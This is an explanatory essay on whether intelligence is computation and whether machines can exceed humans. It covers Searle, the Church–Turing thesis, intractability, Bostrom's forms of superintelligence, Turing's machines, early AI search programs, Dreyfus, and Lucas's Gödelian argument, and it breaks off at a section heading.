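# Is intelligence computation, and can machines exceed human intelligence?

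## What is being asked, and the concepts needed

Computationalism is the view that thinking is a kind of computation. On this view, a person who does a sum, plans a journey or recognises a face is carrying out exact steps, most of them without noticing, and a machine made of different materials could carry out the same steps. Some researchers in artificial intelligence hold a more specific version, in which reasoning is a search for an algorithm (a list of exact steps) that solves the task at hand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, computationalism was the orthodox view for many years after cognitive science took it up in the 1960s, but rival views have challenged it more recently. *Intelligence as Computation* (Brock, 2024), in which a roboticist tries to restate the view for every discipline that studies intelligence, still describes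 it as the dominant one.

Whether intelligence is computation and whether machines can exceed human intelligence are separate questions, and their answers can differ. Suppose that intelligence is computation, but that finding or running the right program would take more resources than engineers could ever have. Machines would then remain less intelligent than humans. Or suppose that human understanding depends on the chemistry of living brains, so that no program understands anything. A machine might still prove more theorems than mathematicians and design better drugs than chemists.

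### Three claims that come apart

Most of the confusion comes from running together three claims:

- The simulation claim: a computer can simulate whatever a brain does.
- Computationalism: intelligence consists in computation.
- The performance claim: a computer can match or exceed people at intellectual tasks.

The philosopher John Searle thought it obvious that a computer can simulate the brain and that the mind is not a program. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, he argued that a computer can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps. He thought this applied to the brain as much as to the weather or the New York stock market.

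That argument holds only if a precise enough description exists. Searle relies on the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine (Alan Turing's 1936 model of a simple computing device) can work out whatever a person can by following exact rules. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains, "computation" in 1936 meant the work of human computers, people who calculated by rote for a living. The thesis is about what such clerks can do, and doesn't by itself establish that every process in living tissue breaks down into steps a clerk could follow. That further claim needs support from physics or biology.

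Even if the simulation claim is true, computationalism doesn't follow. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, pointed out that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to make us wet, and asked why we should expect a simulation of understanding to understand. This objection blocks the inference, but it is a much weaker argument that computationalism is false, because some simulations are the thing they simulate. For example, a laptop simulating a pocket calculator gives correct sums. Adding only requires producing the right numeral from the numerals given, whereas rain has to be wet. The dispute is over whether thinking is more like adding or more like rain.

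Searle discusses a version of this reply, in which brains process information and rainstorms don't, so a computer running the brain's program does what matters. He answers that if "processing information" includes knowing what the symbols mean, the computer isn't doing it. If it doesn't include that, then a thermostat or a hurricane processes information too, and the likeness between computer and brain is too common to be interesting. A computationalist will want to reject the first of these claims, but that dispute is about meaning, and the storm example can't settle it.

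Computationalists claim that the mind is literally a computing system. This is a weaker claim than the slogan "the brain is a computer" suggests because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a system can compute without being programmable. The main difficulty is keeping the claim from becoming trivial. Searle argued that on the textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program's structure. Brock partly accepts this and starts from the position that all physical processes are computations. He then counts only processes that contribute to an agent's behaviour, and takes intelligence to be the subset of those that depends on certain special principles, which he describes as yet to be determined. This makes the claim non-trivial but leaves most of its content to future research.

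The performance claim doesn't depend on either of the other two. Simulating flight doesn't produce flight, and an aircraft outpaces every bird without being or simulating one, using fixed wings and an engine. Brock similarly advises engineers to learn from biology while staying open to solutions that biology has not invented. Even Searle does not dispute the performance claim. He says his desk adding machine has calculating capacities but no mental states, and he allows that a system could match a native Chinese speaker's answers while understanding nothing.

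Computationalism would still lend the performance claim some support. If the brain gets its results by following steps, a machine that follows the same steps at a usable speed gets the same results. This argument depends heavily on the machine being fast enough, and the next few definitions are mainly there to show how heavily.

Both questions are about capability. Whether a highly capable system would also be conscious is a separate problem, because a system might be highly capable without having any experience.

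### Algorithms, tasks and the cost of an answer

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that can be followed without insight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds two conditions to the usual definition: the procedure must produce its result in a finite number of steps, and a person must be able, at least in principle, to carry it out with only paper and pencil. Long division as taught in school is an algorithm, but the instruction "Think of a good opening sentence" is not, because following it takes insight.

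A task is a problem together with a test that tells whether a proposed answer solves it. For example, the problem might be to put thirty numbered cards in rising order. The test is then whether every card is in the row and no number is smaller than the one before it. One algorithm is to find the smallest number in the pile, place that card next in the row, and repeat with the remaining cards. This takes 29 + 28 + … + 1 = 435 comparisons, which a clerk could do in well under an hour. A thirty-first card would add 30 more comparisons.

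Now take thirty cities and ask for the shortest round trip that visits each of them once. There is an obvious algorithm here as well: write down every route, add up the distances, keep the shortest. Fix the starting city and the other twenty-nine can come in any order, which gives 29 × 28 × … × 1 possibilities. Halve that, because a route and its reverse have the same length:

29! / 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10^30 routes.

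A machine that checked a billion routes a second would need about 140 trillion years to check every round trip through 30 cities, which is about ten thousand times the age of the universe. Adding a thirty-first city multiplies the number of routes by 30.

Both tasks are computable, meaning that some algorithm works out the answer, however long it takes. Some problems are not computable. In 1936 Turing and the logician Alonzo Church each proved that no algorithm can decide, for every formula of standard predicate logic, whether that formula is provable. Turing's paper also described a universal machine, which can carry out any algorithm given to it as data, so "computable" need not be defined separately for each make of computer.

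A task is intractable if it is computable in principle but needs time that grows too fast with the size of the problem to be usable. The round trip, known as the travelling salesman problem, is the standard classroom example, and the Computer Science Field Guide's *Complexity and Tractability* introduces it as one. So it may come as a surprise that mathematicians solve large cases of it all the time. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports the shortest walking tour of 383 Korean mountain peaks, which a desktop computer found in 0.88 seconds. For the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, the team began from a table of more than three billion walking times, one for each pair of bars, and ended with a tour of just over 178 days and a proof that no tour is shorter. (The proof matters. The task was to find the shortest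 tour, so a tour without a proof would not have passed the test.)

Trying every route is hopeless, but people who are good at the traveling salesman problem don't do that. In *Exact solutions to the traveling salesman problem*, Cook writes that if P ≠ NP, no method can perform well as the number of cities goes to infinity. (P ≠ NP is the unproven conjecture, which most computer scientists believe, that some tasks have answers that are quick to check but slow to find.) Cook complains that people take this to mean realistic cases can't be solved exactly, which ignores nearly seventy years of mathematics. In 1949, Julia Robinson was still giving fifty cities as an example of a case for which someone ought to find a method.

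The success has limits. Scientific American's *Traveling Salesman* describes a set of 100,000 points whose tour traces out the Mona Lisa. That is not many more stops than the Korean bars, yet computations were still closing in on the best tour when the article appeared. Intractability describes how the computation required grows over all the cases of a task, so it reveals rather little about how hard a particular case will be.

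Brock observes that digital, analogue and neural computers can probably all compute the same things in principle, so computability won't distinguish an intelligent system from a useless one, though the amount of computation needed might. Even steering a flat shape around flat obstacles belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method, yet animals and people solve versions of it every day. He suggests asking whether some large and relevant subset of cases can be solved with a feasible amount of computation. That seems the right question to ask of any argument that intelligence is too hard for machines, or that machines must be able to achieve it because it is computable.

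### What it would mean to exceed people

"Exceed" is at least as ambiguous as "intelligence". A machine could do what people do, only faster. It could do things that people can't manage at any realistic speed, or be good at more kinds of things than any one person is. There could also be a great many machines, better organised than we are. Most of the vocabulary for these distinctions comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* separates speed, quality and collective forms of superintelligence (a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual domains).

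Speed is the easiest to define. *Speed superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Pablo that follows the book, describes a system that does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Wilks (2019) doubts that this counts as more intelligence, because enough parallel hardware can always supply more raw speed. The round trip through thirty cities gives his doubt some support. If the machine that tries every route ran a million times faster, it would get from thirty cities to only thirty-four in the same 140 trillion years. The mathematicians reached 81,998 cities by using better methods. But plenty of intellectual work already has a decent method and is only slow. For that work, a machine that got through a year's reading in a minute would be formidable, whether or not we called it more intelligent.

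Quality is the sense most people have in mind. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, defines it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, explains this by analogy with the gap between other animals and us, in that the system can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice. The qualifier "in practice" is necessary because, by the definition of an algorithm, a person with unlimited paper and patience can follow any algorithm, so nothing computable is out of human reach in principle. But a person may never find the algorithm, or live long enough to finish it. Speed and quality are therefore less separate than they look, although the example of the thirty-four cities shows that one is a very poor substitute for the other.

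A collective superintelligence gets its ability from numbers and organisation. Bostrom compares it with any cognitive system that now exists, which seems to include companies and scientific communities as well as individuals. A collective does best on work that splits into parts. *Superintelligence 5* points out that ten people searching the internet for a single fact will find it only a little sooner than one person would. One reader in the discussion claimed, from four lists of significant advances, that output per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation. Another replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The counts are one commenter's own, so they are weak evidence, but either explanation would be a reason to doubt that a million artificial researchers would produce a million times the research.

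The remaining question is how many fields a machine must outdo humans in. Calculators surpassed everyone at arithmetic long ago, but people didn't feel surpassed because calculators did nothing else. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. No human meets that standard, since the best chemist is not also the best lawyer. The comparison is therefore with an imaginary person who has the abilities of the top expert in each field.

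People switch between these standards in public debate, sometimes within a single article. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, from September 2026, reports a petition that defines superintelligence as outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It also quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's 1960s definition of an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that surpasses "any man, however clever". Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, gives the example of a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion of us together. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that present systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution says that people still have the upper hand in skills such as multitasking. Mitchell and West are talking about breadth, which is hard to match even in an ordinary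 person, so a system could beat every living specialist in some branch of mathematics without proving either of them wrong.

The comparison with humanity's institutions is the hardest to define, because the institutions own computers. Mathematicians found the tour of the Korean bars using seventy years of other people's published methods and a great deal of computer time. To exceed humanity in this sense, a machine would have to outperform people who can use every earlier machine.

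## From Turing's machine to reasoning as search, 1936 to 1976

### One machine for every algorithm

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, gave an exact account of what counts as a method by describing an imaginary machine, modelled on a person calculating with a pencil on squared paper. Showing that no method exists requires such an account, whereas showing that one exists only requires producing it.

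The machine has a tape divided into squares, and each square is blank or holds one symbol from a finite set. It scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. Its state and the symbol on the scanned square together settle what it does next. It can write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its state. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, leaving a blank square after each digit for rough notes. It needs four states:

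- State 1: print 0, move right, go to state 2.
- State 2: move right, go to state 3.
- State 3: print 1, move right, go to state 4.
- State 4: move right, go to state 1.

Turing argued that even so crude a device can do everything a human calculator can, because the human calculator is limited in the same ways. A person can use only finitely many different symbols, because in an infinite set some would look too alike to tell apart. Turing assumed for much the same reason that only finitely many states of mind matter. People can also take in only so much at a glance. A reader who meets "Theorem 157767733443477" in a very long paper has to check the number digit by digit. Large steps therefore break up into small ones, which the machine can do. Turing conceded that arguments of this sort are in the end appeals to intuition.

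A machine's table of rules is a string of symbols, and Turing showed how to turn any such table into a single whole number. The four-state machine above becomes a number with forty-seven digits. One machine's table can therefore go on another machine's tape. Turing wrote out the rules for a universal machine, which looks up the rule that fits the other machine's current state and symbol, records the result, and repeats. The same machine can then do a new task when given new data, which is why one laptop can do the accounts and play chess.

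### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. The halting problem is to find an algorithm that determines, for any program and any data, whether the program eventually stops when it runs on those data. Running the program and waiting doesn't settle the matter, since a program that has run for a year might stop tomorrow. No algorithm can do it, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose that there is such an algorithm, and call it the checker. For every program and every set of data it gives the right answer, "stops" or "runs for ever", after a finite time.
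2. Use the checker to build another program, the reverser. The reverser takes the text of a program and runs the checker to find out what that program does when its data are its own text.
3. If the checker's answer is "stops", the reverser goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs for ever", the reverser stops.
4. The reverser is a program too, so give it its own text. If it stops, the checker's answer was "runs for ever", which was wrong. If it never stops, the checker's answer was "stops", which was also wrong.
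5. The checker therefore gets at least one case wrong, which contradicts step 1. No such checker exists.

This is the modern version; Turing's own proof in 1936 was about which machines get stuck when they are meant to go on printing digits for ever. He imagined a machine that tests every machine's number in turn and copies a digit from each machine that doesn't get stuck. When it reaches its own number, it has to copy the digit it is still working out, so it gets stuck.

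The result doesn't rule out determining whether a particular program stops. It is easy to see, for example, that the four-state machine never does. But no single method works for all programs, so anyone who tries to solve tasks by trying out programs has no general test to weed out in advance the ones that never finish.

### What the Church–Turing thesis leaves open

The Church–Turing thesis can't be a theorem like the halting result, because it equates an exact definition with the informal idea of working by rote. The main evidence for it is that very different attempts to make that idea exact agree. Church offered two definitions, one built on recursion and the other on repeated substitution. Neither uses a machine, yet both pick out exactly the functions that Turing's machines can compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the logician Kurt Gödel called Church's proposal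 "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and seems to have accepted the thesis only after he saw Turing's analysis. Another logician, Emil Post, regarded it as a working hypothesis that needed continual checking.

None of this evidence concerns brains, since the thesis is only about what people can do by rote. Pigliucci (2013), a philosopher, complains that defenders of strong versions of computationalism invoke the thesis as if it proved their view mathematically. He is right that it doesn't. It doesn't count against their view either, since a brain may well be the kind of system that a Turing machine can match. (Some writers have stretched the thesis to cover every physical process, which is a much bolder claim under the same name.)

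### Turing on search and learning

In a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, "Intelligent Machinery", Turing suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. In intellectual search, a single brain looks for a combination with some desired property, such as a series of steps that proves a theorem. Evolutionary search is for combinations of genes that promote survival. In cultural search, the whole human community looks for techniques. A person spends about twenty years absorbing those that other people found, and may then add a few more.

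The suggestion becomes a real claim once someone specifies the candidates, the order in which they are tried, and the test they must pass. Without those details it is nearly empty, because almost anything that ends in an answer could count as a search for it. Turing's report gave few such details.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, set aside the question "Can machines think?" as too vague and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years computers with about a billion binary digits of storage would play well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the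 players correctly after five minutes.

The imitation game tests performance. Winning it takes a good deal of ability, but a machine may lose simply because it isn't much like a person. Turing admitted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but do it so differently from us that it lost. A man pretending to be a machine would do badly too, because his slow arithmetic would give him away.

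Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. He estimated that sixty people working at that rate could write the program in fifty years if they discarded nothing, which comes to about a billion digits. He preferred to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. The process would resemble evolution but should be faster, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

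Part of the child machine's education would use rewards, which make the behaviour just before them more likely to recur, and punishments, which make it less likely. But Turing noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing its text, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. The machine would therefore also need instruction in some language.

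Turing described learning as a search for a form of behaviour that satisfies the teacher. He illustrated two ways to search with a small task, finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One could count up from 51, which reaches the answer, 81, on the thirty-first try, or pick numbers at random. For learning he favoured random choice, because there are probably many satisfactory ways to behave and a systematic search might begin with an enormous stretch that contains none of them.

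### The objections Turing answered

Turing replied to nine objections to thinking machines. One, based on telepathy, has dated badly, although Turing thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming. He also discussed the argument from Gödel's theorem that human reasoning can do more than any machine, and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson's demand that a machine write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Both led to large debates.

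In 1842, Ada Lovelace objected that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, could do only what people know how to order it to perform. Turing first replied that machines often surprised him, because nobody sees at once everything that follows from what they know. His better reply was that the teacher of a learning machine, such as his child machine, will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it. People who train neural networks are in this position today. They choose how the network learns, but they don't choose, and often can't describe, the rules it ends up with.

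Another objection is that a digital machine moves in distinct steps, while in the nervous system a slight error in the size of one impulse may make a large difference later. Turing agreed that the nervous system is certainly not a digital machine, but he answered that a digital machine could still give the right sort of answers. He compared the problem to imitating the calculating machines of his day that worked with continuous quantities and were slightly inaccurate. If the task were to give the value of π, a digital computer could fool an interrogator by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities for each. Imitating answers in this way is a much weaker result than building a working model of a particular brain.

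The argument from informality of behaviour, as Turing called it, turned out to matter most for the next thirty years of research. It starts from the claim that no set of rules says what a person should do in every possible situation. A driver who has learned to stop at red and go at green may one day meet a light that shows both. Turing accepted this claim but denied that it means people are not machines. He distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can know and act on, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as they apply to a human body. People may obey a complete set of laws of behaviour even if they have no complete set of rules of conduct.

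This reply is a good defence of machines in general, but it doesn't help a programmer much. The programmers of the 1950s did not know the brain's laws of behaviour, so they wrote something much closer to rules of conduct.

### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956 to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. It looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem that would imply that theorem, then tried to prove whatever was still missing. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter.

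Its successor, the General Problem Solver, dates from about 1957 and kept the general method separate from the facts about any one kind of problem. Newell and Simon said in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, that many of its basic mechanisms came from records of people thinking aloud while solving problems. The central one is means-ends analysis. The program compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, takes an action that reduces that kind of difference, and compares again. If the action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a new goal.

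Newell and Simon illustrate the method with the equation 9X + 5 = 2X + 17. The goal is an equation with X alone on the left and a number on the right.

1. There is a 2X on the right that the goal doesn't have. Subtract 2X from both sides, which gives 7X + 5 = 17.
2. There is a 5 on the left that the goal doesn't have. Subtract 5 from both sides, which gives 7X = 12.
3. X still has a 7 in front of it. Divide both sides by 7, which gives X = 12/7.

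A program could also solve such equations by trying numbers until one fitted, but on this equation it would run forever if it tried only whole numbers. Means-ends analysis solves it in three steps, with no wrong ones, because it uses two kinds of knowledge: every permitted step leaves the solution unchanged, and the remaining difference shows which step to take.

Newell and Simon count a process as search even when it has only one branch to follow at each step. They also say that the amount of search does not measure intelligence. In their view, a problem is hard because it would take a great deal of search if the solver knew less.

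### Two hypotheses about intelligence

The 1975 lecture made two general claims based on two decades of such programs. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns that can stand for objects or processes. It combines symbols into larger structures and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those structures. A general-purpose computer is the obvious example.

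The physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system could be organised to show the same range of intelligence as humans. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out, when analysed, to be a symbol system.

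The heuristic search hypothesis is that such systems solve problems by representing possible solutions as symbol structures, then generating and gradually modifying these structures until one passes the test for a solution. This fills in the missing parts of Turing's suggestion, and is nearly the same as the definition of a task as a problem with a test.

Newell and Simon insisted that both hypotheses were empirical and could be false. Their evidence for sufficiency was the growing list of programs that did something intelligent, and their evidence for necessity was the success of such programs as models of human problem solving. They also argued that nobody had offered a specific rival. That argument was reasonable in 1975, but it is much weaker now that neural networks are a specific rival. It is hard to find anything in these networks that corresponds to a symbol in Newell and Simon's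 sense.

One can defend the hypothesis by counting every 0 and 1 in a computer as a symbol. *Physical symbol system* quotes David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, who observe that the sufficiency of symbol systems for intelligence is then a given, unless one is a dualist or some sort of mystic. This reduces the hypothesis to the claim that intelligence can be put in digital form, with no account of how intelligence works.

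### The combinatorial explosion

Newell and Simon thought that the main job of intelligence was to limit search. If every position leads to B new ones, a search D steps ahead reaches B^D positions. A typical chess position allows about 35 legal moves. The table compares a program that considers all of them with one that considers only the three most promising.

| Moves ahead | All 35 moves | Best 3 moves |
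|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 9 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 81 |
| 6 | about 1.8 billion | 729 |
| 10 | about 2.8 million billion | 59,049 |

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that picks out the promising moves. It only postpones the explosion in positions, since considering just three moves at each turn still produces about 3.5 billion positions twenty moves ahead. It can also miss the winning move if that move is ranked fourth.

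Some methods reduce the work of a search without changing its result. Chess programs from about 1958 used alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining replies to a move once one reply refutes it. In the best case this cuts the 1.8 billion positions at six moves ahead to about 86,000.

Human experts avoid far more search than that. Newell and Simon reported that grandmasters seldom look at more than a hundred branches, while programs of the day might look at a million. They attributed the difference to recognition, and estimated that a master knows about 50,000 patterns and the moves they suggest. Their account of how people play has lasted better than their conclusion that brute-force search was not a promising way to play good chess. That conclusion was wrong, since the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 searched on a scale no human could approach.

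Sometimes the best way to solve a problem is to describe it differently. An example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. Trying every arrangement would take practically for ever. But the two missing corners are the same colour, and each domino covers one square of each colour, so it can't be done. Newell and Simon suggested that a program might find this argument by searching through ways of representing the problem, and admitted that this was largely unexplored.

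### Dreyfus and the frame problem

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, thought that research on reasoning as search had left most of intelligence unexplored. He made this case in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that a chess player first notices something important on the board, such as an undefended rook, and only then works through moves. The programs imitated only the second step, after a human had done the first by deciding what they would represent and what they could ignore.

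A defender of search can answer that the player did search, but quickly and without noticing. Introspection can't rule this out, so Dreyfus's case would have been weak if it had relied only on how chess feels to the player. But he also had an argument about rules. Suppose a program picks out the relevant facts by following a rule. The rule will have exceptions, as the rule about traffic lights does, so the program needs to tell when the rule applies. If it uses another rule for that, that rule will have exceptions too, and so on. People avoid this regress somehow, and Dreyfus concluded that they don't do it by following rules.

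In 1969 two artificial intelligence researchers, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, independently described a related difficulty, which they called the frame problem. They wanted programs to reason about actions in formal logic. While trying to prove that one person could get into conversation with another by telephone, they had to state explicitly that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number, because logic alone does not guarantee this. In general, with n actions and m changeable facts, a programmer might have to write as many as m × n statements that a particular action leaves a particular fact unchanged. A modest household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 facts could need 100,000 of these statements, nearly all too obvious for a person to think of.

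Logicians later found compact ways to state that things stay as they are unless some action changes them, which largely solved the narrow version of the frame problem. The wider version is Dreyfus's problem. A robot that moves a table has to work out which of its thousand beliefs to reconsider. Checking all of them takes too long, and checking only the relevant ones requires it to already know which ones are relevant.

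### Learning what is relevant

The usual reply today is that a machine can learn what is relevant without anyone writing down the rule. AlphaZero learned which moves were worth searching by playing against itself, and language models learn from enormous amounts of text which parts of a passage are relevant to the next word. Turing's child machine was a proposal of this kind. So, in a way, were Newell and Simon's 50,000 chess patterns, but a chess master had learned those over years of play, and nobody knew how to teach them to a machine in the same way.

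Anyone who gives this reply has to accept much of Dreyfus's criticism. The researchers he criticised hoped to state human know-how as explicit rules and facts, and the systems that learned relevance did not get it that way. But his argument is limited, because the regress arises only if something has to interpret each rule before applying it. A trained network multiplies and adds numbers that training has adjusted, so some inputs affect the output more than others without the network consulting a rule about relevance. One of Turing's clerks could do each multiplication with pencil and paper. So a sense of what matters can come from exact steps even though none of the steps is a rule about what matters. In Turing's terms, the network has laws of behaviour without rules of conduct. Dreyfus had a good case against one way of programming computers, but it doesn't apply to computationalism as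 such.

In 1988 he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, accepted that networks might avoid the older difficulties, but pointed out that any set of examples fits many different generalisations. A network might learn every example correctly and still treat a new case in a way that no person would. They suggested that it might need a brain much like ours, and perhaps a human body and human needs, to generalise as we do. Language models are evidence against the strong form of this argument, since they learn much of the human sense of relevance from text, without a body. The weaker form, that a network may not generalise as people do, is harder to dismiss. We can infer little from a network's success on cases that resemble its training data about how it will handle unusual ones, such as a traffic light showing red and green together.

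## The argument from Gödel's theorem, 1961 to 2026

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) argued that Gödel's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, proves that no machine can be an adequate model of the human mind. His argument was directed at every way of programming computers, whereas Dreyfus later argued against only one. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose took up Lucas's argument in 1989 and gave it a new form in 1994. Logicians have mostly rejected it, but in doing so they have worked out what does follow from the theorem.

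### A true sentence that a system can't prove

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules are exact enough that an algorithm can check any proof. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for reasoning about whole numbers, is an example. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial.

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it leaves some statement about whole numbers undecided, which means that the system proves neither the statement nor its denial. Call the system F. The main part of the proof goes roughly like this:

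1. Give every statement and every proof in F a code number, much as Turing later did with his machines' tables. Whether number y codes a proof of statement number x is then a question of arithmetic, and F can answer it by calculation.
2. Build a sentence, G, that amounts to "No number codes a proof of G in F."
3. Suppose that F proves G. Then some number codes that proof, and F can confirm this by calculation. So F also proves that some number codes a proof of G, which is the denial of G, and F is inconsistent.
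4. If F is consistent, then, it doesn't prove G. But that is exactly what G means, so G is true.

G manages to be about itself without using the word "this". An English version, adapted from the philosopher W. V. Quine, is: "Is unprovable when preceded by its own quotation" is unprovable when preceded by its own quotation. Anyone who writes the phrase in quotation marks, and then again without them, ends up with the same sentence. (To show that F doesn't prove the denial of G either, Gödel needed slightly more than consistency. Barkley Rosser later found a different sentence for which consistency is enough.)

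The four steps are simple enough to be carried out within F, so F proves "If F is consistent, then G." If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which it can't. Therefore no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it causes most of the problems with Lucas's argument.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

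1. A machine has a fixed number of kinds of operation and a fixed number of starting assumptions, so everything it can ever produce as true corresponds to a theorem of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So for every machine there is something that a mind can do and the machine can't, and no machine is a complete model of a mind.

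Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, explained that he could have used Turing's theorem on the halting problem, which is easier to prove and applies to machines directly. He preferred Gödel's because it raises questions about truth.

The first premise covers neural networks as well as programs that reason in formal logic. A network's calculations are an algorithm, so another algorithm could list every arithmetical statement the network would ever assert, and some formal system has those statements among its theorems. Pointing out that neural networks don't use axioms therefore doesn't answer the argument.

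The natural reply is to add the missing sentence to the machine as a new axiom, but that produces a new machine with its own Gödel sentence. A programmer could also have the machine add each new Gödel sentence automatically, forever. Lucas answered that some finite rule must generate these additions, so the enlarged system is still a formal system and has a Gödel sentence too.

Turing had played down this kind of argument in 1950, saying that a person can only triumph over one machine at a time, and that some other machine could have answered the question. Lucas replied that this would matter if he were asking whether minds or machines are superior, but he was asking whether they are the same. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist has to go first, by naming one machine that can do everything a mind can do, and then has to stick to that choice. This is a good answer to Turing,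 but in giving it, Lucas conceded that the question on which the machine fails is trivial, and that machines may do better than people in nearly every other respect.

### Knowing that a system is consistent

The third premise is false as it stands. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent then G is true, and F also proves this conditional. To go further than F, a person has to know that F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman.

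The gap hardly matters for Peano arithmetic, since nearly every mathematician is confident that this system is consistent. But Lucas let the mechanist choose the machine. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, takes Peano arithmetic and adds the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an extra axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that every whole number passes a certain test. If some number fails, Peano arithmetic can confirm the failure by calculation, so the enlarged system contradicts itself. If every number passes, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. So anyone who knows whether the enlarged system is consistent also knows whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and in 2018 nobody knew that.

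No algorithm can determine, for every formal system, whether it is consistent. Lucas could say that an idealised mind would eventually find out, but that would assume from the outset that minds outdo machines.

The same difficulty affects Lucas's argument about machines that guess. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that adopts unproved conjectures as axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas answered that such a machine guesses either at random, and so is not a model of intelligence, or by a rule, and so corresponds to a formal system like any other. That is true, but the more of a machine's guesses we count among its conclusions, the less reason we have to think those conclusions are consistent.

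### People who make mistakes

Putnam also suggested to Lucas in conversation that people are inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, so Gödel's theorem doesn't limit it. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes. He said that a person who notices one gives up one side of it, whereas an inconsistent system would prove any statement.

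This is a fair description of people, but it changes the subject from what people conclude to what they would conclude if someone removed all their mistakes. The argument then works only if someone knows that the remaining conclusions are consistent. Mathematicians have been wrong about consistency before. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was deeply rooted in common sense and turned out to be inconsistent.

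Penrose (1996), answering nine critics of his second book on the subject, makes the best case for disregarding mathematicians' mistakes. He argues that mathematicians can correct their errors, given enough time, because there is an impersonal standard to measure them against, and that most of science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were unsound at its root. He also asks how mathematicians could recognise a standard that is beyond computation if they were only computers. He concedes that it may not seem unreasonable to think that real mathematicians are computational even though their ideal isn't. This weakens his argument more than he thinks, because real mathematicians get only part of the way towards the ideal, and algorithms can do that too. Peano arithmetic, for example, proves infinitely many truths but not all of them.

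Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, rejects the argument without relying on the objection that humans make errors. If the argument failed only because of human error, he points out, no sound system (one that proves only truths) could match our ability in arithmetic, and our unsoundness would somehow be essential to seeing that Gödel sentences are true. He finds that implausible. He thinks a defender of artificial intelligence can naturally hold that our reasoning may amount to a sound formal system whose soundness we can't establish.

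### Gödel's disjunction

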